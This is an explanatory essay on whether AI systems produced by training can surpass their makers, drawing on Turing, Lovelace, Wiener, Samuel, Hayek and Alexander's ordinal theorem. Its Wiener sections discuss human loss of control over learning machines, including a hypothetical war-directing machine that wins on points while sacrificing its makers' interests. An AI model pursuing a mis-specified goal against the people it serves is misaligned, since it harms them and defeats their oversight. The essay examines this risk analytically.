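# Whether AI systems built by training or self-organisation can exceed the intelligence of their designers

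## What it means for an AI system to exceed its designers

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can become more intelligent than its makers is one of the oldest questions about computers. Many people have answered no, arguing that a machine only does what its makers told it to do and so can produce no more than they put in. The main reply is that this argument holds at most for a machine whose makers write out its behaviour by hand, and fails for one that acquires its abilities through training. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "exceed" and "designer" each have several meanings.

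The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them both effective and dangerous. He granted that people may in principle always be able to work out eventually why a machine behaved as it did, but he worried that they might do so too late to prevent harm. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he brakes. The owner of a bottle factory who sets it to maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Neither accident needs a machine cleverer than its owner, but Wiener thought cleverness would make matters worse. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and compared the owner of such a machine to a slaveholder who wants his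 slave to be both intelligent and obedient.

AI companies now voice a similar worry about their own products. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. They expected the problem of control to remain even if AI systems' goals reliably matched people's, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Setting a clear limit of this kind requires a clear definition of what it means for AI to be ahead of people.

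### Direct design, training and self-organisation

Direct design means writing out the rules by which a system acts, so that its makers could in principle state each rule and the reason for it. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an example in an essay on chess published in 1953. He assigned a value to each piece (pawn 1, knight 3, bishop 3½, rook 5, queen 10) and had the machine look at all its own moves and all the replies, follow captures further, and pick the move that led to the best ratio of White's total to Black's. He could defend details such as his choice of the ratio over the difference. The difference gives a player who is ahead no reason to exchange pieces, though doing so is usually sound chess. If White leads by 20 points to 10 and the players swap rooks, the difference stays at 10 while the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

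Training means automatically adjusting a system's internal numbers so that it scores better on examples or tasks. The designers specify the adjustment procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers. Many systems combine training with direct design. Wiener described checkers programs, one of which learned to beat its own programmer. These programs considered only factors that people had listed, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, but they determined how much each factor should count by comparing games won with games lost.

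Self-organisation is a looser idea, in which a system changes its own structure through its own activity and surroundings, without a maker specifying the result. Wiener described the brain this way, as a system that relies on its ability to turn itself into a new machine. In 1948 Turing sketched artificial versions, which he called "unorganised machines". These were networks of simple neuron-like elements, connected largely at random. A trainer's pulses would switch some connections on and others off until the network could do a job.

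The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby concluded in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself. He defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes it from one state to the next. Such a rule cannot rewrite itself, so if it seems to change, something outside the part under observation has changed it. Ashby's own demonstration machine, the homeostat, appeared to rearrange its circuits until it became stable, but a higher-level mechanism rearranged them by feeding in random changes. Similarly, today's AI systems are reorganised by a training procedure that people wrote, working on data that people mostly supplied. Calling these systems "self-organising" does not settle whether they can surpass those people.

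### How training works

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula. Its inputs are numbers that represent, for example, the brightness of each dot in a picture or fragments of text. The network multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this through many layers, and the final numbers represent an answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless.

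A network with a single weight is enough to show how they improve. Let the output be *w* times the input, and suppose that for an input of 2 the right answer is 6. With *w* = 1 the output is 2, which is 4 too low. Take the square of the miss as the error, *E* = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, d*E*/d*w*, meaning how fast the error changes as the weight changes; here it is −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. The training procedure then makes a small correction against the slope:

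*w* ← *w* − η · d*E*/d*w*

where η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05 the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.28, and after ten corrections it stands at about 2.99. The right value is 3. Nobody typed in the 3. The programmer supplied an example, a way to measure error and a rule for correcting it, and the number followed.

In this toy case the programmer could have solved for 3 in his head. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of weights or more. For each batch of examples, the computer computes the slope for each weight and adjusts it slightly. Nobody could solve for the weights by hand or say in advance what they should be.

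Developers usually build such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. This is about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred and about 0.7 for one in two. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this error over a vast body of text. This favours weights that capture spelling, grammar, facts and patterns of argument, since all of these help to predict what a writer will put next.

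Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The training signal is whatever marks one output as better than another, such as a won game, a proof that passes a checker or a person's rating. It can also come from another AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that when developers train models to behave well, another AI usually judges the models' conduct against a written set of principles.

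The makers therefore choose the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), the data, the training signal and the amount of computing power, but they do not write the rules by which the finished system turns a question into an answer. Pachocki said that "AI is grown more than designed," through one straightforward step repeated an enormous number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but he held that no description people can fully understand captures how the whole system works. He called the largest training runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. His account carries some weight because he has every professional reason to know what his own systems are doing.

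Nobody wrote the rules that a trained system runs on, so one simple argument for a ceiling on its intelligence, that its makers must have thought of every rule themselves, does not apply. This alone does not show that the system exceeds its makers, because a badly trained network also runs on rules that nobody wrote, and it does nothing well.

### Ahead in what, and ahead of whom

An AI system can exceed a person in speed or accuracy. It can also exceed a person in judgement, which here means choosing well among too many possibilities to work through, by identifying which ones deserve attention and estimating their value. Or it can exceed people in nearly everything they use their minds for. Wiener already distinguished the modest versions from the ambitious ones, noting that machines that do not surpass human intelligence in any way may still surpass people at particular tasks because they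 are faster and more exact.

Whether a system exceeds its designers also depends on whom it is compared with. A single designer is the easiest to exceed, since he or she may be bad at the task. A chess program that beats a programmer who plays poorly has achieved little. A team is harder to exceed because its members make up for each other's gaps, and the best specialist in the world is harder still. "Designer" can also mean everyone whose knowledge goes into a system, which for a language model includes the millions of people who wrote its training text. Exceeding all of them, each in their own field, is much harder than exceeding the engineers who ran the training.

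Public statements about superintelligence use other measures. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Altman told a summit in India that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. This compares the total capacity of machines with that of humanity, so it could come true through a huge number of copies of a system no cleverer than an ordinary graduate. OpenAI has also used a stricter test. Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, reported that the company describes superintelligence as outperforming the smartest people even when AI assists them. This standard rises as AI tools improve, because better tools also improve the performance of the people who use them.

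### Beating a designer and outplaying him

In the early 1950s, people often said that nobody could program a machine to play better chess than they played themselves. Turing compared this to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He wrote that both claims sound as if they must have a neat proof, but that both are false as far as he knew. Speed alone could refute the chess claim, since a fast machine might look a move further ahead than its programmer could in the same time.

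He also saw that speed helps less than one might expect. He estimated that a man might need 45 seconds to count the 30 legal moves in a typical position, and a machine 1 second. But if every position offers 30 moves, looking ahead by one more move by either side multiplies the work by 30. If both examine every possibility, a machine 45 times as fast as its programmer therefore sees only about one move further in the same time.

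With enough hardware, the advantage still becomes overwhelming. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 256 processors to examine 200 million possible moves a second and looked as many as fourteen turns ahead. Jack Copeland, the editor of Turing's papers, attributed progress in computer chess much more to hardware than to advances in AI. He quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that a computer beating a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning at weight-lifting.

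Chomsky's joke depends on the distinction between beating a designer by any means and outplaying him through better judgement. One way to tell which has happened is to let the designer and the program each examine only fifty positions before moving. If the program still wins, it is better at choosing the positions or at valuing them. If its advantage disappears, it had been winning by calculation. Turing's own chess rules would have had little chance against him in such a match. He called them "a caricature of my own play" and reported that they led to the same kinds of oversight as he made himself. In the game he published, they lost to a weak player in 29 moves.

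Training somewhat blurs the line between calculation and judgement. A trained chess program may look at few positions and evaluate them very well, but only because an immense amount of calculation went into training it. One could call its evaluations stored calculation rather than judgement, but it seems more consistent to count only the calculation done while choosing a move, since a grandmaster's feel for a position also comes from thousands of hours of earlier play and study, and nobody denies that it is judgement.

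### Four hard cases

A pocket calculator is faster and more accurate at arithmetic than the engineers who designed it, and probably than anyone alive. It was also designed directly, by people who know every rule it follows and could check any answer by applying the same rules with pencil and paper. If "exceed" means speed and accuracy at one task, machines exceeded their designers long ago. People who deny that machines can exceed their designers don't dispute this, so the calculator is not a counterexample to their claim.

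The chess engine with hand-written rules is a harder case for the sceptic. Its programmer can explain each rule, but may be unable to say why it chose a particular move without repeating a search that would take him years. He might never have found the move himself, and it may be better than his. So even when people design a system directly, their own ability does not limit its results. The sceptic can still say that people supplied the engine's method of valuing positions, and that it has beaten its programmer without being the better player.

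In a 1947 lecture, Turing compared a machine that could modify its own instructions to a pupil who learns much from a teacher but adds even more through his own efforts. After running for some time, the machine might work in a way its makers had not foreseen. Pupils often surpass their teachers. A teacher supplies examples and corrections, roughly as the makers of a neural network supply data and a training signal, so the comparison shows that people can train an ability they lack. But the pupil has a human brain that the teacher did not make, and he can read books by people who know more than the teacher does. Someone who believes that designers cannot be exceeded may answer that the pupil's extra ability came from the brain or the books. They could then ask where a trained network's extra ability would come from, if engineers supplied the architecture and other people supplied the text.

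A company can outperform its founder. A founder who cannot keep the accounts or design the product can hire people who can, or hire someone to hire them. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, used the directors of a large firm who appoint a personnel manager as an example of "selecting that which will do the main selecting", and built on it an argument that a machine can outdo its designer. The company may surpass its founder in nearly everything but surpass the best person in each department only in the amount of work it gets done. Similarly, a language model could far exceed any one of the people whose writing it learned from in breadth, yet fall short of each of them in their own speciality. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether trained systems can move beyond this position.

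### Which senses are in dispute

Machines can clearly exceed their designers in some senses. They do arithmetic faster and more accurately than all of humanity, and some programs have beaten the individuals who wrote them. People disagree about whether machines can exceed human judgement, especially that of the best specialists or of everyone whose work went into the training. They also disagree about whether machines can be superior in every area, and whether any number of wins at separate tasks would amount to greater intelligence.

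Whether an AI system exceeds its designers in every ability is hard to measure. Pachocki wrote that present training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify, so test scores are likely to overstate a system's other abilities. He also regarded machine and human intelligence as not directly comparable. In 1960, Wiener expected that the brain would long remain better than machines at some level of thinking, even if that level kept rising. Both thought a machine could be dangerous without surpassing people in everything. Wiener thought it could be enough for a machine to act faster than people could follow, and Pachocki thought an AI system becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, whichever ones those are.

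## Whether a machine can give back only what its makers put in

The traditional argument for a ceiling on machine intelligence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine does only what its program determines.
2. The program comes from the machine's makers.
3. So any intelligence the machine shows is really its makers' intelligence.

It does not follow from the above that the machine cannot be more intelligent than its makers, though people usually conclude this. The makers' intelligence might go in and something greater come out. The argument can rule this out only with the further premise that an effect can never contain more than its cause.

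### Lovelace and the meaning of "program"

The best-known statement of the objection comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. As quoted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had observed in 1949 that her remark does not rule out machines that learn. She was describing only the Analytical Engine, and nothing she knew about it suggested that it could learn.

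Turing also argued that if even one digital computer can learn, the Analytical Engine could in principle have learned too. The Engine was universal, meaning that with a suitable program and enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. He thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

Others have defended a stronger version of her view. In an essay in The American Scholar, Mark Halpern argued that a computer cannot think, and that its value lies in preserving "our thoughts in executable form". This describes Turing's chess rules well, since Turing himself decided what a rook was worth. It fits a neural network less well, because nobody chose the values of its individual weights. In *The Challenge to the Computer*, a posthumously reissued essay, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler (2022) accepted that a fully programmed computer does only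 what its program determines. He thought the serious question was about what he called robots, machines that people build to simulate human learning, problem-solving and discovery.

For trained systems, no single meaning of "program" makes both of the argument's premises true. The word can mean the code that engineers typed, which sets out the training procedure and the network's arithmetic. The makers wrote that code, but it does not determine how the finished system behaves. The same code produces a model that writes French if it trains on French text and one that writes Japanese if it trains on Japanese. "Program" can also mean everything that determines the system's behaviour, including the weights. No computer departs from its program in this sense, but the makers did not write most of it.

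A defender can repair the argument by counting more people as makers, including everyone who wrote the training text. This is reasonable, and for a language model it nearly makes the second premise true. But the repaired argument shows only that the model's intelligence came from very many people, and it still depends on the premise that nothing greater can come out than went in.

### Descartes' principle

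René Descartes gave the most general version of that premise in his *Meditations* (1641), where he held that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He used this principle to argue that his idea of a perfect being could only have come from a perfect being. Applied to AI, it would mean that a mind cannot come from a lesser mind.

The rule that a thing can give out only what was put into it does not hold for every quantity. A match can burn down a forest, and two poor chess players can have a child who becomes a grandmaster. Some quantities, such as energy, do obey a rule like this, and the heat of the forest fire came from the wood rather than the match. Intelligence might too, but someone would have to show that it does.

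In objections that Descartes published with his *Meditations*, critics pointed out that flies and plants seemed to arise from sun, rain and earth, none of which is alive. He replied in part that if a fly had some perfection that sun, rain and earth lacked, something else must have helped to cause it.

That reply saves the principle but makes it useless as an argument about designers. The engineers are only part of the total cause of a trained system, which also includes its data, the results of its attempts at tasks, and an enormous number of small corrections that computers carried out. A system could therefore exceed the engineers, and even everyone who wrote its training text, without containing more than its total cause. If the sceptic counts only the designers, the example of the match and the forest applies again.

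### The pupil's discoveries

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing listed several reasons people gave for denying that machines could be intelligent. One was that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects that of its creator. Turing thought this was like crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but he would not claim the results unless he had communicated them to the pupil. He might expect roughly the sort of thing the pupil would do without foreseeing the details.

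We can test what a maker has put into a machine by asking what knowledge the maker gave it directly. Turing wrote the value of a rook into his chess rules, so he could claim that knowledge as his own. An engineer who trains a network on the outcomes of games gives it no such value, even if the finished network treats rooks correctly.

But the reply is about who may claim a result, and it leaves open whether the pupil is any better than the teacher. A pupil who works through a page of long divisions gets answers that nobody gave him, but the teacher could have found them all in ten minutes. To show that the pupil has gone further, one has to show that he discovered something the teacher could not have.

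### What surprise shows

In the 1950 paper, Turing took up another form of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him very often, and admitted that this was because he worked out what to expect hurriedly. He would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, and forget by the time of the experiment that he had only assumed it.

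On this account, his own carelessness caused the surprises, so they are poor evidence that the machine originated anything. Most people are surprised to learn that a sheet of paper a tenth of a millimetre thick would reach past the Moon if they could fold it 42 times. They are surprised because they haven't done the doubling, not because the calculator that gives the answer has had an original idea. A device that produces random numbers has no intelligence, yet it is even more surprising, since nobody can predict any of the numbers.

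Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that finding a person or a book surprising takes just as much of a creative act. This is a fair point against anyone who raises the objection only for machines, but it does not show that surprise is evidence of intelligence.

His next point is much better. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us make a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. If this were true, there would be "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". But a person who has read only Euclid's axioms doesn't know geometry. The axioms fit on a page, yet mathematicians took centuries to find the theorems that follow from them.

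So it is more useful to ask whether the maker could have got the same result without the machine, and how long he would have needed, than whether the machine surprised him. For the folded paper, he would have needed a minute or two. But a processor that carries out a billion simple steps a second does in one second what would take a person nearly 32 years at one step a second, without sleep. A year of its work would take him a billion years. The maker had no way to get such a result himself, even if one can say it was in the program all along.

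Near the end of the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection with a comparison to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, and produce on average less than one idea for each idea they receive. A few are above the critical size, and an idea that enters them may lead to a whole theory. He asked whether people could make a machine of that sort, but said that such passages were meant to encourage belief rather than to serve as convincing arguments. The comparison still shows a gap in the objection. Both kinds of mind get ideas from outside, so receiving ideas that way does not determine how many a mind will produce.

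### Origin, credit and ability

The claim that a machine's intelligence really belongs to its makers can mean at least three things: that its ability came from them, that they deserve the praise or blame for what it does, or that it is no better at the task than they are. Only the third would set an upper limit on machine intelligence, and most of the arguments for the objection support the other two.

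Suppose two computers hold identical chess networks. One network got its weights from months of training. A genius worked out every weight in the other and typed it in. She deserves far more credit for her network than the engineers do for theirs, but under the same conditions the two networks will play the same moves and beat the same opponents. Someone who knew everything about where each network came from, and who deserved the credit, would still have to watch a game to find out how well they play.

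A system's origins can limit its ability, but only through some particular mechanism. A parrot that can only repeat what it hears will never produce a sentence that nobody has said to it. The sceptic would need to show that training likewise leaves AI systems able only to repeat. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how training works, and the fact that the system had makers adds nothing to it.

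Recent philosophical work on creativity has looked closely at who deserves credit. Many philosophers hold that creativity requires conscious intention. Berys Gaut gives the example of a person who accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful picture. The person has not been creative, even though the picture may be original. If AI systems have no intentions, then on this view they cannot be creative either. One might then try to credit their work to the programmers, those who selected the training data, and the users who wrote the prompts.

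Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reject this way of assigning credit. They argue that none of these people can accurately picture what a large system will produce, so none of them can have intended it. A user's prompt usually leaves most choices open, and some image generators rewrite the prompt before acting on it. They allow that the case may be different for a small model whose builder also selects the data and writes the prompts.

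Foresight seems too strict a test for credit. A chemist who builds an AI system to search for new antibiotics intends it to find one, even though she cannot picture the molecule, and it would be odd to give her no credit if it succeeds. One could also divide the credit among everyone involved. Pearson and colleagues object that this clashes with a growing tendency to treat the AI system itself as the source of the creativity. Their evidence for this tendency includes counts of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news articles, but they acknowledge that some of those uses may come from writers who deny that such a thing exists. How people talk is also weak evidence about who deserves credit. The division of credit does not affect the question of ability, because the antibiotic works equally well whoever is credited with it.

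They propose treating creativity as an ability. A system has it if its internal organisation lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not by luck. Knowing that someone designed a system for this purpose is some evidence that it has the ability, but does not justify attributing the results to the designer's intentions. They would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it could not explain any of them. This approach also suits the question of whether a machine has surpassed its maker, because a single win may be luck, unlike a long run of wins.

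### Wiener and Samuel on control

People have also taken the objection as a reason not to worry, since a machine that can give back only what they put in would seem to stay under their control. Wiener attacked this inference in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* published in adapted form the following May. He said the man in the street believed that nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it, and that people often took this to mean they could interfere at any time and change what the machine was doing.

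Wiener answered that people may understand a machine only after the harm is done. He saw no guarantee that they would catch up even within a given number of generations. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense how his limbs are placed. A working off switch likewise does not help an operator who cannot tell when to press it. Wiener also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

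Wiener thought that learning made this problem worse, because the designer loses track of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He gave the example of a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it. If the game's rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

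That September, *Science* published a reply by Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the learning checkers program that Wiener's case drew on. Samuel called his reply a refutation. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he said, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The dispute reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a page from 1960 with a headline reporting that IBM experts saw no threat of electronic brains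 taking over the world.

Samuel's passage makes more sense as a claim about purposes than about skill. In his view, people supply all of a machine's aims, however skilled it becomes at pursuing them. He cannot have meant that a machine is never better than its maker at anything, since he had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

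Even if Samuel was right that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in, Wiener could still be right that people may lose control. The machine in Wiener's war example has no will of its own. It pursues exactly the victory that people told it to pursue, but they told it to pursue the wrong thing. Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions helps to explain how this could happen. Suppose that a programmer specifies victory on points as the goal, along with rules for working out how to achieve it. In Samuel's sense, he has then put in every step that follows, which may include sacrificing his own cities. But he won't know that this step is there unless he works it out, and assuming that he already knows it is the mistake Turing described ten years earlier.

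Samuel's position is stronger on responsibility. If people supply a machine's aims, they can't blame the machine for the harm it causes. Wiener had no reason to disagree, since he urged people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they wanted.

Samuel's view of the danger stayed the same. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and as a way to give machines some of the difficult problems that then required human intelligence. Nearly two decades later, Samuel (1981) commented on a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener, then much less worried, had held that the dangers of the machine were merely those of human stupidity in material form. Samuel agreed and called the paper level-headed. He contrasted it with the *Science* article, where he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".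 He judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

In the same comments, Samuel argued that Wiener had underestimated what computers would be able to do. In the early paper, Wiener had denied that machines were about to take over translation or speech transcription without human help. By 1981 Samuel expected computers to move into many of the areas that Wiener had thought closed to them, while remaining calm about control. He was right that no catastrophe had happened. But nearly all the computers in use by then followed rules that people had written, so their record provided little evidence about machines that learn their own strategies, which had worried Wiener most.

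### Playing against one's own creature

Wiener returned to the relation between maker and machine in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. He began with the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, one of his own creatures. The contest is a sham if God is strictly all-powerful, but if it is real, God might lose to a creature who seems to owe him all his power to act. Wiener asked whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature.

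The inventor of a game-playing machine has limited abilities, so people can test whether it can beat him by having the two play. Samuel's program beat him fairly consistently for a time, but he was able to win again after some more instruction and practice, so the game was a real contest that either side could lose.

Wiener considered the reply that the designer had built all this unexpected intelligence into the machine, and accepted that this was "true in one sense". But he denied that the designer must have foreseen all of the machine's new habits, because a designer who had foreseen them all would have had no difficulty beating it.

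This inference does not hold for every game. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles, has a known winning method. A machine that follows the method from a winning position will beat its maker even if he can predict every move it makes. Wiener had already set such games aside as uninteresting because people know their complete theory. The inference is much more convincing for checkers as people played it then. Samuel's program still made mistakes, especially towards the end of a game, and an opponent who knew them in advance could have prepared for them.

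Wiener also admitted that the machine almost certainly had a narrower choice of policies than a human player, but he thought both were limited in essentially the same way. Although the rules of checkers allow a person to adopt any policy, in practice he can choose only among those that his intelligence and imagination allow him to think of.

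## Whether a maker can write out a mind better than its own

Someone who writes out a machine's behaviour by hand seems to face the same limit, since they can write only the rules they can think of. So even if trained systems can surpass their makers, directly designed ones may not be able to. The informal argument is that a designer has to understand a rule to write it down, and anyone who understands a rule can follow it with pencil and paper. On this argument, the designer could do anything the machine can, given enough time.

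That conclusion is correct but weak, because "enough time" may be far longer than a lifetime and because, as Turing pointed out, knowing a rule doesn't mean knowing its consequences. For example, a ten-year-old can fully understand a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. But nobody sees just by reading the rule that repeating it takes 26 to 1 in ten steps, while 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

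### Abilities that people cannot put into words

A more serious difficulty for direct design is that people can do many things without being able to say how. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They had shown that a network of simple neuron-like elements can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Nobody could therefore precisely describe a mental ability and prove that no machine could have it, but someone still had to supply the description.

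Von Neumann's example was recognising triangles. A figure with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outline, and triangles only suggested by shading. The list has no clear limit, and recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. He thought it possible that the wiring of the visual brain is itself the simplest description of that ability, so that any description in words would be longer and harder to handle. In the discussion after the lecture, he guessed that people could describe the outward functions of the nervous system in ten or twenty years. But he suspected that a network designed from that description would be much larger than a real brain, and perhaps too large to fit in the physical universe.

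Even when people can put the workings of a mind into words, the description may be too long to write out. In his 1950 paper, Turing estimated that sixty programmers, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day, might write out an adult mind in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. The program would be roughly a billion digits long. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thought a billion was probably too low but found the working time plausible for programmers with modern tools. Turing preferred to program something like a child's mind and then teach it.

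These are limits on what people can write, and they apply most strongly to abilities people already have. They don't imply that a hand-written program must be worse than its author at things the author can describe.

### Hayek and Gödel on what a maker can know

In his book on psychology, *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek regarded perception as a kind of classification, in which the brain sorts nerve impulses by how they relate to other impulses. He argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. If objects differ in ten features, each either present or absent, a single object is one combination of the ten, but a device that sorts objects by all of them must be able to respond in 1,024 different ways. On this view, explaining a brain in full detail would take something more complex than that brain. *Beyond Complexity* (2011)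 summarises Hayek's conclusion that the mind can never fully explain itself and that people can give only an "explanation of the principle" for phenomena this complex. If a designer has to explain a mind completely before he can write it out, he can't, even in principle, write out one as complex as his own.

The number of responses a device can give is a poor measure of how complex it has to be. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so a sorter may need hardly more parts than the things it sorts. A designer also doesn't have to hold the whole design in his head. He can write down and check one part, forget its details while he works on the next, and leave other parts to colleagues. Hayek's concession that we can understand the principle by which a mind works weakens the conclusion further, because someone who understands only how a mind learns may know enough to build one, just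 as a gardener can grow an oak without knowing how it will branch.

In a 1951 lecture, the logician Kurt Gödel said that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", because they have only the properties he gave them. The mathematician Samuel Alexander quotes this remark in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) as an anticipation of his own argument. Gödel was discussing the foundations of mathematics rather than machines, and the remark is plainly false of human programmers. Whoever invented the halving-and-tripling rule specified it completely, but still had to work out what happens when it starts from 27. The remark is much more plausible for a creator who sees every consequence of what he knows, and Alexander proved a theorem about creators of that kind.

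### Alexander's theorem

Alexander ranked minds using the ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence and continue past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. ω·2 comes after all of those, and ω² comes much later. The ordinals go up without end, but any descent through them must end. From ω, for example, any step down lands on a whole number, perhaps a million or a trillion, and only finitely many steps remain from there.

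He named ordinals with computer programs that print other programs. A program counts as a name if everything it prints is also a name, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing therefore counts as a name, and all other names are built up from it.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal it names |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
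| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that starts with End and keeps wrapping the latest program in another Print | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, for ever | ω |
| Print(the program for ω) | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The same loop, started from the program for ω | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, for ever | ω·2 |

Going from 1 to 2, or from ω to ω + 1, takes no imagination. Reaching ω or ω·2 requires noticing a pattern and writing a loop that completes it. Reaching ω² requires noticing that those loops form a pattern too. Alexander conjectured that each such jump requires strictly more intelligence than the one before. No machine can complete this progression, because a program that printed all the names and nothing else would itself be a name, so it would have to print itself and name an ordinal greater than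 its own.

An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it can knowingly name. An agent that recognised only the programs that name 0, 1 and 2 would have rank 3. One that recognised the programs for all the whole numbers, but not the one for ω, would have rank ω. The agent must be truthful, meaning that everything it knows is true, because otherwise false names could raise its rank.

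Now suppose that a truthful maker builds a truthful machine, and that the maker knows both the machine's code and the fact that it is truthful. The proof that the maker ranks higher has four steps:

1. Imagine ordering the machine to spend eternity listing every program that it knows to be a name.
2. The maker knows the machine's code, so it can write a program, P, that prints exactly this list. It only has to paste the code into a simulator, and never has to run it.
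3. The maker knows that the machine is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list really is a name. It follows that P is a name too.
4. P names the smallest ordinal greater than everything on the list, which is the machine's own rank. The maker therefore knows a name for that ordinal, and its own rank must be higher still.

If the machine ranks at ω, for example, the maker ranks at ω + 1 or above. If the machine then builds another machine under the same conditions, the new one ranks lower still. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain of makers must end, though it may be very long. Whether or not the ranking measures intelligence, there can be no endless series of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next.

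Some obvious ways around the theorem fail. A maker could choose at random among several designs, but to be sure the result is truthful, it would have to know that each design is truthful, so each would rank below the maker. A machine could print a copy of itself, which would rank equal to it. But by a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a truthful machine of this idealised kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it cannot know both the copy's code and its truthfulness.

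In 2019 Alexander presented the theorem as a reason to doubt that machines could go on designing ever more intelligent machines. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, put more weight on the ways in which its conditions can fail. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can attempt any reasonable task.)

### Where the theorem stops applying

Alexander's agents know every logical consequence of what they know. A human maker doesn't, so the theorem ranks him by what he could deduce with unlimited time, whereas in practice what matters is what he can deduce within his career.

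The maker's advantage is also rather narrow. Alexander's maker wins by naming whatever ordinal lies just beyond the machine's reach. Similarly, a child who is allowed to answer "yours plus one" will always win a contest to name the bigger number, without necessarily knowing more about numbers. The proof doesn't require the maker to be quicker or better at solving problems, and Alexander accepts that a machine may outperform its maker at both. He expects that successive generations of machines might look more and more capable for a while even as this one kind of knowledge shrank.

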